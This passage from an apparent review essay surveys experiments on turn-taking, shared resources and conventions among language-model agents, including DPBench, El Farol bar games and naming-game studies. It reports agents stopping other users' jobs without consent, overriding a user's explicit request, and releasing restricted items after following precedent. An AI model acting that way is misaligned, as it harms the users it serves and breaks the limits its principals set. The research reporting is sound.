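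When people take turns, one of them usually starts the turn-taking, as Cason and colleagues' "teachers" did, by making a move that is not the best response to what they expect the other player to do in that round. A model could do this if it planned several rounds ahead and treated its partner as able to learn. Kang's planning procedure looks ahead, but it assumes the partner follows a pattern from a fixed list. In the lists Kang analyses for this game, no pattern responds to the other player's moves, so teaching such a partner would be pointless.

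One-step prediction can even prevent a match. Suppose A and B each predict that the other will repeat its last choice, and both begin by picking their own favourites. In the next round A switches to the afternoon and B to the morning, so they miss each other again and keep swapping. Kang's theorem rules this out by assuming that the agents learn to predict correctly. A real model might need many rounds to learn to do this, or might never learn.

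Two players who are both willing to take turns can still fail to coordinate. Akata and colleagues programmed an alternating script to open with the other player's favourite, as a courtesy. When two copies of the script played each other, both opened this way and so chose different options. Both then switched every round, and they never matched in ten rounds. The random start in Lau and Mui's strategy avoids this problem.

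### Tests of newer models

No published study seems to show whether current frontier models start taking turns in a repeated Battle of the Sexes when nothing in the prompt suggests it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still relies on the GPT-4 result when it discusses turn-taking. It says that human players, unlike GPT-4, typically alternate. This slightly overstates how often people alternate, since fewer than half of Arifovic and Ledyard's pairs did so.

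The nearest recent evidence concerns single rounds. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model played several kinds of game once, without communicating, and knew that their partner was a copy. Their results were compared with a Nash equilibrium, presumably the one in which each player randomises separately. In most two-player games, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several of the models with public weights scored above this equilibrium and came close to the best joint result. But the models with public weights scored below it in the Battle of the Sexes and in anti-coordination games, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

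This fits the difficulty identical agents have in getting started. When two copies only need to pick the same thing, each can succeed by reasoning that its partner will think as it does. In the Battle of the Sexes, that reasoning does not help unless the copies can also agree on something that distinguishes them, such as which of them is player 1. Two copies that used their player numbers this way would match in the first round, but if they kept doing so, the same side would always get its favourite.

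Affonso's set of 38 games includes two versions of the Battle of the Sexes, with the payoffs of 10 and 7 swapped between the options. A model that merely prefers one label will favour player 1 in the first version and player 2 in the second, so future tests could use the swap to distinguish this preference from a convention of deferring to player 1. A test of turn-taking would also have to record whose preferred option the players chose each time they matched, and run well beyond ten rounds.

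## Groups of language models sharing a scarce resource

When five agents want a slot that only one can use, turn-taking becomes a rotation, and each agent needs to know the order as well as who got the slot last. If an agent joins, leaves or misses its turn, the agents must all change the order in the same way. Either each agent must keep a copy of the order, or the booking platform must keep one for all of them.

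Identical models also tend to make the same choice at the same time, which can overcrowd one option and leave another unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents each submit one job to either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B could process two. When copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 began with A. The ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

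*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports a similar effect in the Minority Game, in which agents repeatedly choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. A frontier model's advantage over a weaker model shrank as more of the players were copies of the frontier model, which is consistent with the copies acting alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* reports that several models had the same problem in anti-coordination games, even when they knew their partner was a copy.

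### Five philosophers and five forks

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced the best-known puzzle about shared resources, the Dining Philosophers problem, in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat until someone puts one down, a situation programmers call a deadlock.

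In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had copies of a language model play the dining philosophers. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down any forks it held, or wait. After a meal, both forks went back on the table. The prompt asked the agents to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group, and share them fairly. A run lasted up to 30 steps and counted as a deadlock if every fork was taken and no agent held two.

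When five agents acted at once without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 25 per cent of runs with GPT-5.2, 55 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5, 70 per cent with Grok 4.1, 77 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick and 90 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five models date from 2025. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13.3 per cent of runs, because they seldom all made the same move. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs, too few to tell whether GPT-5.2 did worse than random play.

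Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst, and changed what the five agents were given.

| Condition | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game but no goal | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Standard prompt | 90% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
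| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Advice to wait now and then | 0% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Ordering rule | 0% | 0.73 | 0.41 |

One round of messages made almost no difference. The agents all announced their plans at the same time, and if the plans clashed, they could not revise them before moving. With three rounds, they could respond to each other. The messages were not binding, but after three rounds the agents did what they had announced about 76 per cent of the time. When the agents were given a memory of the last three or five steps instead of messages, the deadlock rate stayed at 85 to 90 per cent.

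The advice to predict the neighbours' moves resembles social chain-of-thought, which made GPT-4 better at matching a partner. Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the advice as an instruction to reason that contains no rule for coordinating. However, the prompt also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to grab a fork at once, and this hint may have contributed as much to the improvement as the predictions did.

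The fairness score is 1 if all the philosophers eat equally often and falls as the meals become less equal. A group in which nobody eats therefore gets a perfect score, as the first row shows. The 0.83 for the standard prompt mostly reflects runs with few or no meals. The Q-learning agents that kept colliding over the honey jar looked fair for a similar reason.

The ordering rule produced the most meals and the lowest fairness, with the same scores in every run. Under this rule, even-numbered philosophers reach for their right fork first and odd-numbered ones for their left, and anyone whose first fork is taken waits. Philosophers 0 and 1 therefore both reach first for the fork between them, as do 2 and 3. The simulator gives a disputed fork to the lower-numbered philosopher, so 1 and 3 lose, wait as instructed, and lose again when the fork becomes free.

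If a meal ties up both forks for one extra step, 30 steps under this rule give philosopher 2 ten meals, philosophers 0 and 4 six each, and philosophers 1 and 3 none. These counts match the published throughput of 22 meals and, with the usual correction for small groups, the published fairness score of 0.409. The rule prevented deadlock, but probably by making the same two of the five agents defer for the whole run, so that they never ate. With three rounds of messages, the agents ate about a quarter fewer meals but shared them more evenly.

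Larger groups deadlocked less often. With ten agents instead of five, the rate fell from 90 to 10 per cent for Gemini and from 77 to 17 per cent for Llama. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with more agents. This is probably only part of the explanation, because if most deadlocks came from all the agents independently choosing the same side on the first move, a rate of 90 per cent with five agents would imply about 81 per cent with ten, not the observed 10 per cent. The result is also weak evidence about the effects of crowding, since the number of forks grew with the group and each agent still competed with only two neighbours.

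### Waiting for someone else to act

When the agents acted one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60 per cent of runs, slightly more than when its copies all moved at once, and Grok 4.1 deadlocked in 25 per cent. GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and the random players never did. Deadlock should be easy to avoid when agents act in sequence, because each can see what the previous one did.

Claude's failed runs timed out rather than ending in the classic deadlock, in which every fork is taken. The agents alternated between waiting and reaching for forks they could not get, and no agent ever held two forks or put one down. About 36 per cent of the moves in these runs were waits, compared with 11 per cent in Gemini's successful runs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since an agent that is already stuck has more reason to wait.

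Waiting like this is a failed form of deference. Giving way helps the group only if another agent then goes ahead, and here each agent held back as if another were about to go. An agent that waits while holding a fork isn't even giving way, because its neighbour can't use that fork. The two polite scripts in the previous section, which each opened with the other's favourite, failed for much the same reason.

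Claude's groups averaged 0.078 meals per step, more than Gemini's 0.057, even though most of their runs produced no meals. Once an agent started, its group ate fairly often. The 60 per cent therefore does not mean that Claude was worse at the task overall. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that a prompt discouraging waiting would probably reduce the stalls, but they did not test one.

### Competing for places at a bar

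The economist Brian Arthur based another standard problem on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that was enjoyable on music nights unless too many people came. Everyone decides independently whether to go, and the evening is a success only if attendance stays within a limit. Taking turns would solve the problem. With four people and two places, for example, two could go one week and the other two the next.

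In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds with three or four agents and one or two places. If more agents went than there were places, all who went lost. The agents could not communicate, but they knew the size of the group, the number of places and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. Many had a personality in their prompt, such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian.

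In the baseline, each agent goes to the bar with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. With four agents and two places, that probability is one half, and the bar is overfilled in 31.25 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overfilled it in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and groups of larger ones (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5 per cent. Mori and Johnson caution that personalities and the method of adding randomness also differed between runs, so model size may not explain the gap.

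The personality in the prompt had a large effect. With three agents and one place, a group of cautious agents overfilled the bar in 25 per cent of rounds, about the same as the baseline's 25.9 per cent. Groups of contrarians did so in 70 per cent of rounds, agents told that patterns repeat in 81 per cent, and optimists in 89 per cent.

However, with three agents and one place, the scoring gave them little reason to do better. An agent gained a point if it went to the bar and there was room, or if it stayed at home and the bar was overfull. Otherwise it lost a point. If one agent went, it gained a point and the two at home each lost one. If two went, they each lost a point and the one at home gained one. The group's total was the same either way, so a group trying to collect points had no reason to prefer taking turns to permanent overcrowding. With four agents and two places, the group scored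 highest when exactly two went, so this problem did not arise.

Mori and Johnson used a clustering algorithm to sort the 154 agents from all the experiments into three types. The fourth column shows the share of rounds in which each type got a place, which can be calculated from the other figures they report.

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which it went | Rounds in which it got a place | Average longest wait |
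|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | about 11% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | about 38% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | about 2% | 74 rounds |

Mori and Johnson call these types tribes, but they are clusters from an algorithm that had to produce three, not groups that formed within a game. The prompts partly determined which cluster an agent ended up in. More than half of the cautious agents were in the conservative cluster, and nearly three quarters of the optimists were in the opportunistic one.

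The best evidence on whether the agents took turns is how long they waited for a place. In a rotation, no agent in these games would wait more than two rounds. Yet even for the most successful type, the longest wait averaged 11 rounds, and three conservative agents never got a place in 100 rounds. No type emerged that steadily went about as often as the capacity allowed. Some agents regularly got a place while others were shut out, and when the conservative agents stayed away, they mostly did not free a place for anyone, because the bar was usually overfull anyway.

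The result for large models needs checking, because two of the figures are incompatible unless they come from different experiments. In the experiments with four large models, 19 of the 20 agents were of the aggressive type, whose members went to an overfull bar in only 21 per cent of rounds on average. But if groups of four overfilled the bar in 72.5 per cent of rounds, at least three agents must have gone each time, so the average agent must have been in the crowd in at least 54 per cent of rounds.

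Agents need to know who went last to keep a rotation going, but seeing more of what the others did can also make a group do worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 7B, decide whether to go to a bar with room for seven. Over 20 rounds, the group tended to do worse the more agents each member could observe. Agents moved away from what they had seen others do, and when many of them react to the same thing, attendance swings from too high to too low. A larger model might have used the information better.

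### A bar that agents walk to

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could walk around and message others nearby. The prompt gave them no task or points. Agents in the bar learned from the prompt whether it was comfortable, which it was when fewer than 12 agents were inside.

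Most agents headed for the bar anyway, often after gathering outside first. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the comfortable level. Agents inside the bar chose to stay where they were 42 per cent of the time when it was crowded and 77 per cent of the time when it was comfortable. When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library", the agents stopped gathering beforehand and went in individually, so what the models had learned about bars influenced their behaviour.

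The agents who remained in the bar after it became crowded had been inside longer than those who left. This resembles the rule that whoever already holds an object keeps it, but a simpler explanation is that an agent that has just come in is still near the edge and can leave in a step or two. One agent repeatedly walked out to make room for the others, deferring to them without any rule about whose turn it was to leave. In an additional run with different starting positions, several groups discussed the crowding and left together. That came closest to an agreed way of sharing the bar, but Takata and colleagues do not report that the groups later swapped places.

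### One agent per user or one agent for all

In the experiments so far, the resource was a fork or a place at a bar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used tasks closer to what assistants do, with 77 scenarios in four settings. It compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents in a team could usually message one another, but some teams worked without messages. The models were newer than those in the bar experiments and included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

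In the first, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small to run all their jobs on AI models. Opus 5 teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for an Opus 5 coordinator. Sonnet 5 teams achieved 12 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a Sonnet 5 coordinator. Without messages, Opus 5 teams achieved 7 per cent and Sonnet 5 teams 2 per cent.

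As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this inactivity may be the same excessive waiting as in *DPBench*, on a larger scale. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, though Opus 5 never did. The runs with such interference usually scored higher. Some jobs had to be dropped, and an agent that dropped another user's job without asking raised the total score at that user's expense.

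The second setting was a merge queue, in which programmers wait to add their changes to shared code before a deadline. Four users competed for one or two machines that test the changes. The teams did better than in the first setting, reaching 81 per cent of the best value with Opus 5 and 78 per cent with Sonnet 5, against 92 and 93 per cent for the coordinators. The coordinators almost always merged the more valuable of two changes first, while the teams did so for fewer than half of the pairs.

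In the third, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. To make room, an agent had to move a routine appointment and find that patient a new time. When facts about the urgent cases arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70 per cent of patients and the coordinator for 85 per cent. The gap was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 57 and 93 per cent. In 80 per cent of Opus 5's failures, some agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information was not usually the main problem. Its agents often made the urgent patient wait for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

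The last setting was a group food order or travel booking in which one user made a specific request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed the order before the message arrived. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, at least one agent also overrode the request, for example by removing an item the user had asked for.

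A single coordinator sees every request and can't work against itself, so it is not surprising that it did better. But users may want an agent of their own to press their case, and a single coordinator doesn't give them one. The scores mostly measure the result for the group, and the best plan for the group can leave the same low-priority user with nothing. The tasks were also one-off, so the agents had no later chance to return a favour, and the results can't show whether they would have learned to take turns.

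### What happens when a rule is supplied

Paliskara and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance while keeping the agents separate. In the budget setting, adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. With a further instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. At the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one, and the teams with a leader reached 97 per cent. At the clinic, instructions that included a ban on passing urgent patients on to anything other than a same-day visit raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent across all scenarios.

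A rule helped only if it addressed the cause of the failure. For the group bookings, letting only a leader place the order helped no more than running the task again. Among the runs that had failed with Opus 5, 73 per cent succeeded when agents had to read their messages before placing an order, compared with 46 per cent when the task was simply rerun.

Ezaki and colleagues found that a rule also has to apply to every agent. In their main test, nine agents each had one decision left, and all had seen proof that server A was working. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. Every group of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 sent all nine jobs to A, so A finished six and B did none. The researchers then gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1. Under one rule, agents with numbers below 0.22 sent their jobs to B and the rest sent theirs to A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and finished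 an average of 7.46 of a possible eight jobs.

A partial rule assigned low-numbered agents to B and let the others choose. It worked for Haiku, whose other agents all went to A as before. But it lowered GPT-6 Luna's average from 6.25 jobs to 5.25, because more than half of the agents free to choose also went to B. Luna did no better with the complete rule, so a clear instruction does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

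Some models can use a difference between agents to coordinate without being given a rule. When the nine Sol agents had different numbers and no instructions about them, they finished 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 6.00 when they had no numbers and 5.12 when they all had the same one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved with different numbers, but Haiku kept sending everything to A. A developer who relies on agents to coordinate without a rule is therefore relying on behavior that varies from model to model.

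In these experiments, giving the groups a rule worked more reliably than leaving them to develop one. No group is reported to have developed a lasting rotation on its own, although only the bar games gave the groups many rounds in which to try. But the supplied rules decided who should go first by seat number, chance or the value of the job, and only chance gives everyone the same prospects. Moving the philosophers' numbers one place round the table every few steps would probably have let all five eat, but no such rule was tested in these studies.

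## Precedent and shared expectations in populations of language models

The rules that helped in those experiments mostly came from the researchers. A group can also develop a rule of its own if each agent remembers what worked with earlier partners, and the usual way to study this is the naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of language models, usually 24 copies of the same one. The game repeats these steps:

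1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters in a fresh random order, and a record of its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points.
3. Each picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Both add the meeting to their records and drop the oldest entry if there are more than five.

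The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention the group. An agent that has just matched on Q has a reason to choose Q again, but none to consider whether the other 22 agents use it.

Groups of all four models still settled on a single letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B did so within 15 population rounds, a unit of time proportional to group size. The older Llama 2 70B took longer. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of population rounds, and so did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

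Every letter is worth the same to every agent, so the game shows the effect of precedent without a conflict of preference. No agent has a favourite letter to give up in deference or take turns getting. Flint Ashery and colleagues leave unequal payoffs to future work.

### A bias that no single agent has

Groups settled on some of the ten letters more often than others, so the letters were not interchangeable to the models. The favourites differed between models. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M and recorded what a Llama 3.1 agent chose after different histories.

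An agent with an empty record chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is no detectable preference. After one meeting, it almost always kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so the two letters were still even. A bias towards M appeared at the third meeting. An agent that had tried M and then Q without a match chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M without a match chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. M's overall share had risen to 56 per cent. As agents chose M more often, it produced more matches, and all 40 groups ended on it.

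All 40 Llama 3 groups also ended on M, although individual Llama 3 agents initially chose it slightly less than half the time, so a small initial leaning towards M can't explain the result. The evidence for Claude is weaker because its groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, studied much larger groups. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different records of past meetings. The researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word for every record, then used these probabilities to simulate groups without running the model again.

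In groups of 24, meetings between agents could strengthen an agent's initial leaning, reverse it, or create a leaning where there had been none. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of four models behaved almost identically, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. A few chance matches early in a small group can establish either word, but chance averages out as groups grow, so the result depends more on the model's own tendencies. As groups of GPT-4o agents grew, the share that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 63 to 100 per cent. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI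 Agents Societies* (2026) reports a related pattern for opinions, in which the majority's influence stayed steady or grew slightly as groups went from 20 to 500 agents.

### Matching from the first meeting

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with twelve small open-weight models and compared the results with published experiments on people. Ten of the models formed conventions in all or nearly all runs. Six reached agreement after only 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. In the five of these with detailed records, both agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 meetings, whereas random choice would produce a match one time in ten. Precedent can't explain those matches, because many of the agents had not yet met anyone.

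The setup was partly responsible, because all the agents saw the names in the same order and the program counted an unreadable reply as a choice of the first name. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, the five models needed 75 to 129 meetings. They still settled on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its place in the list. A sixth model, Qwen 2.5 7B, now reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. All the models that agreed were still faster than a standard simulation without language models, which needed a median of 2,076 meetings.

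Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so their results don't have this flaw. But they too found a case where agents didn't need precedent to agree. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A at their first meeting, and their groups always settled on A.

Details with no bearing on the game could also determine whether a convention formed. Groups of Phi-3 agents formed one in 90 per cent of runs when the prompt described the agent's personality in a sentence, but in none when the prompt put the same description in a table. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents never formed one until Bin Tareaf gave the agents a self-interested personality, and then they always did.

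### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few committed agents could change an established convention. They started each group with a record of only successful meetings on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
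|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 groups abandoned M only when committed agents were a majority. The Llama 3 figures are not quite comparable with the others, because those agents remembered only three meetings and the researchers ran each test three times instead of ten. For the other models, the committed agents had to succeed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller number might have succeeded with more time.

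In an earlier experiment with people, the tipping point was between 21 and 25 per cent of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and none of the estimates fell in that range. Two models tipped with 20 per cent of the agents committed, and five tipped with 30 or 40 per cent. In two other models, even 40 per cent was never enough. The estimates are the smallest shares that worked among the few he tested, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower.

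Inflexible agents can therefore prevail in groups as they do in pairs, and even one can sometimes convert dozens of others. Nobody gains from this in the naming game, but a company could if the options were worth different amounts to different users.

### When the model decides the outcome

If every large group of GPT-4o agents settles on the same word, it is doubtful whether the group has a convention at all. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, press this point. They propose three tests for whether a regularity in a group is a norm:

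- Behaviour becomes more uniform across the group.
- The regularity depends, or once depended, on the agents' ability to reward or punish one another.
- Separate groups in similar conditions can settle on different regularities.

Anagnou and Salge accept that the 24-agent naming game passes, though only weakly on the third test because of the collective bias. The largest groups that Flint and colleagues simulated fail that test, since repeated runs always end on the same word. Anagnou and Salge compare these groups to trading firms that spend heavily to react faster than their rivals. The firms respond to one another, but every such market ends up in the same race for the highest speed that technology allows, so no group of firms has chosen its outcome.

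Part of the answer depends on how strict the third test should be. Anagnou and Salge require that groups starting from similar conditions reach different outcomes. Lewis requires only that some other regularity could have done the same job, however unlikely it was to arise. Flint and colleagues found that for some models and word pairs both words were stable, so a group that started on the less favoured word would have kept using it. I think those groups have a convention by Lewis's standard.

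This reply does not apply when only one word is stable. Llama 3.1 groups dropped Q even when every agent remembered only successful meetings using Q. Their agreement on M depends at least as much on the model as on what the agents have learned to expect from each other.

A shared behaviour is a convention only if agents also follow it because they expect others to. Uniform behaviour alone does not show this, as with the copies of Llama 2 that always matched on the first option. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) therefore argues that studies of norms among language models should measure the agents' expectations directly. In the naming game, an agent that fails to match its partner usually switches to the partner's letter, which is some indirect evidence of such expectations.

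Critics have also suggested that the models are just reproducing experiments they read about in training, a dispute Bin Tareaf discusses. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the game has no correct letter, so an agent would not learn which one to choose by reading about it. It might still learn to repeat whatever matched last time.

A further limitation in Anagnou and Salge's analysis seems more serious for assistants. The agents tried to match because the prompt gave them points for it. An assistant told to "get a good deal" gets no such points, and the naming game doesn't show which conventions it would form from its own leanings.

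When people value the options differently, the source of a convention also affects who loses by it. Conventions that arise by historical accident will favour different people in different groups, whereas a bias built into a widely used model could favour the same people every time.

### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) arranged 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks where each agent could meet only three neighbours. They compared four decentralised networks, where a few steps connect any two agents, with four they call centralised, most of which have tight clusters joined by a few bridges. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten meetings. Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 meetings.

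| Memory | Network | Matches at the end | Meetings before settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Decentralised | 99.6% | 419 |
| 2 | Centralised | 94.2% | 926 |
| 10 | Decentralised | 85.2% | 615 |
| 10 | Centralised | 89.1% | 190 |

A run has settled when the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, which can be more than one. Centralised networks with long memories settled fastest, but on several letters, with different clusters using different ones. Decentralised networks with short memories came closest to having everyone use a single letter.

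Longer memories left more letters in use in both kinds of network. The agents' choices fit fictitious play, a simple rule in which an agent expects its partner to choose whatever its recent partners chose most often. An agent that remembers only two meetings replaces its whole record after two more, but one that remembers ten partners choosing M must meet six who choose Q before Q is in the majority, and by then its neighbours may have changed again. Fictitious play predicted the choices better than a rule based on which letters had earned the agent points, which is further indirect evidence that the agents act on expectations.

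Fragmentation mainly hurt agents that connected different parts of a network. If some of an agent's neighbours use M and others use Q, it will fail to match some of them whichever it chooses. These agents matched less often in all eight networks, and the difference was larger with a memory of five or ten than with a memory of two. An assistant whose user works with two departments could face the same problem.

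Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the agents' histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94 per cent. Models from different companies seem to respond to a recent history in much the same way, at least when the options are arbitrary letters. The researchers did not run groups that mixed different models.

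### Focal points without a shared history

Two agents that have never met have no precedent to follow, but they may still find the same option obvious. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players tried to choose the same item from a short list without communicating. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1.

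When asked to coordinate, people in Nottingham scored 2.18, while Llama models scored 2.50 among themselves and Qwen models 2.14. But people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions when the researchers combined answers from different model families.

The models failed where they missed cues that people share. When choosing from five times of the week, most people picked Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt placed the players in Nottingham and asked them to choose as people from there would, the models chose Saturday night almost every time. For a list of four American states and Ontario, people converged on Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. The Nottingham prompt did not help with this list, and more reasoning generally did not help either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose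 the first option, although the order of the options varied between runs.

Focal points are harder to coordinate on when each player wants a different outcome. In the Bargaining Table, two players each have a square on a board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, both assign every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player it is assigned to gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Each player wants every disc, but they can use distance as a cue and assign each disc to whoever is closer.

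Aharon and colleagues combined the choices of two GPT-oss models with choices that students had made in an earlier study.

| Model | Added instruction | Student's average | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | none | 18.8 | 28.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | prefer discs the other is unlikely to claim | 26.4 | 24.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | none | 32.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | maximise your own payoff | 31.5 | 27.3 |

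Without extra instructions, the two models earned the same, but the smaller one left its partner with much less, probably because it claimed more of the discs that the student also claimed. A principal who looked only at its model's score would not notice the difference. Telling the larger model to maximise its own payoff slightly lowered both scores.

The larger model's success depends on a cue that both sides can see and that divides the prizes between them. The weekly call has no cue like distance to the square. Aharon and colleagues also note that there is no focal point when different options stand out to the two players. An agent whose principal likes mornings may well find the morning the obvious choice, and its partner may find the afternoon just as obvious.

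### Different favourites, status and earlier rulings

No published study seems to have run the naming game with language models that prefer different options. The payoffs of the weekly call suggest that the results could be quite different. Suppose half of a large group gets 10 points for a morning match and 7 for an afternoon match, and the other half gets the reverse. If every agent insists on its favourite, a morning agent matches half the time and averages 5 points. Switching to afternoons would lower its average to 3.5, so no agent has a reason to change, even though half of all meetings fail.

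An agent in this group gains by giving way only if fewer than 7 in 17 of its partners, about 41 per cent, choose its favourite. Agents with no favourite would all do better by joining whichever option was even slightly ahead. The fast agreement in the naming game may therefore depend on agents having no preferences. Fragmentation may also be less of a failure when tastes differ. If like-minded agents mostly meet one another, each cluster can keep its favourite hour, and only the agents between clusters miss their calls.

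A difference in status could break the deadlock, as ownership does in Maynard Smith's contests over territory. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) makes a similar point about the Snowdrift game, in which each player would rather the other did a job that both need done. The game has equilibria in which one player gives way, but it is unclear how strangers would reach one in a single round without a signal.

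*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models defer to status. GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its partner 76 per cent of the time when they had equal status and 37 per cent when the prompt gave it the higher status. Status unrelated to competence did not automatically give an agent influence. Between equally capable models, however, only a description of their status produced a difference in deference, so a status label could help identical copies decide which goes first. The study was about whose judgement to trust, not whose interests should give way, so an agent that accepts a senior colleague's answer might still insist on its own user's preferred time.

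*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) isolates one element of hierarchy, a manager's power to send work back, while keeping the roles, prompts and models the same. Five models judge the team's output. This is a careful test of whether authority improves the work, but the manager and workers are not competing for anything. No one appears to have tested whether an agent described as junior would give up a slot to a senior one, or whether agents would defer to those that joined earlier.

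There also seems to be no experiment in which agents with conflicting preferences cite earlier rulings to each other. The closest evidence concerns a single model following its own past decisions. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), a model guarded a queue and decided which items to release. After correctly releasing an item that only looked like a restricted one, it became more likely to release the restricted item too. One such precedent was enough to produce the effect, and three more added little. The effect persisted when several ordinary items came between the two, but in most of the affected models it disappeared when the prompt stated each item's status.

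An assistant with the same tendency might give up the morning once for a good reason and then keep giving it up because it had done so before, even if its partner had expected to take turns.

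## Negotiation, contracts and mediators

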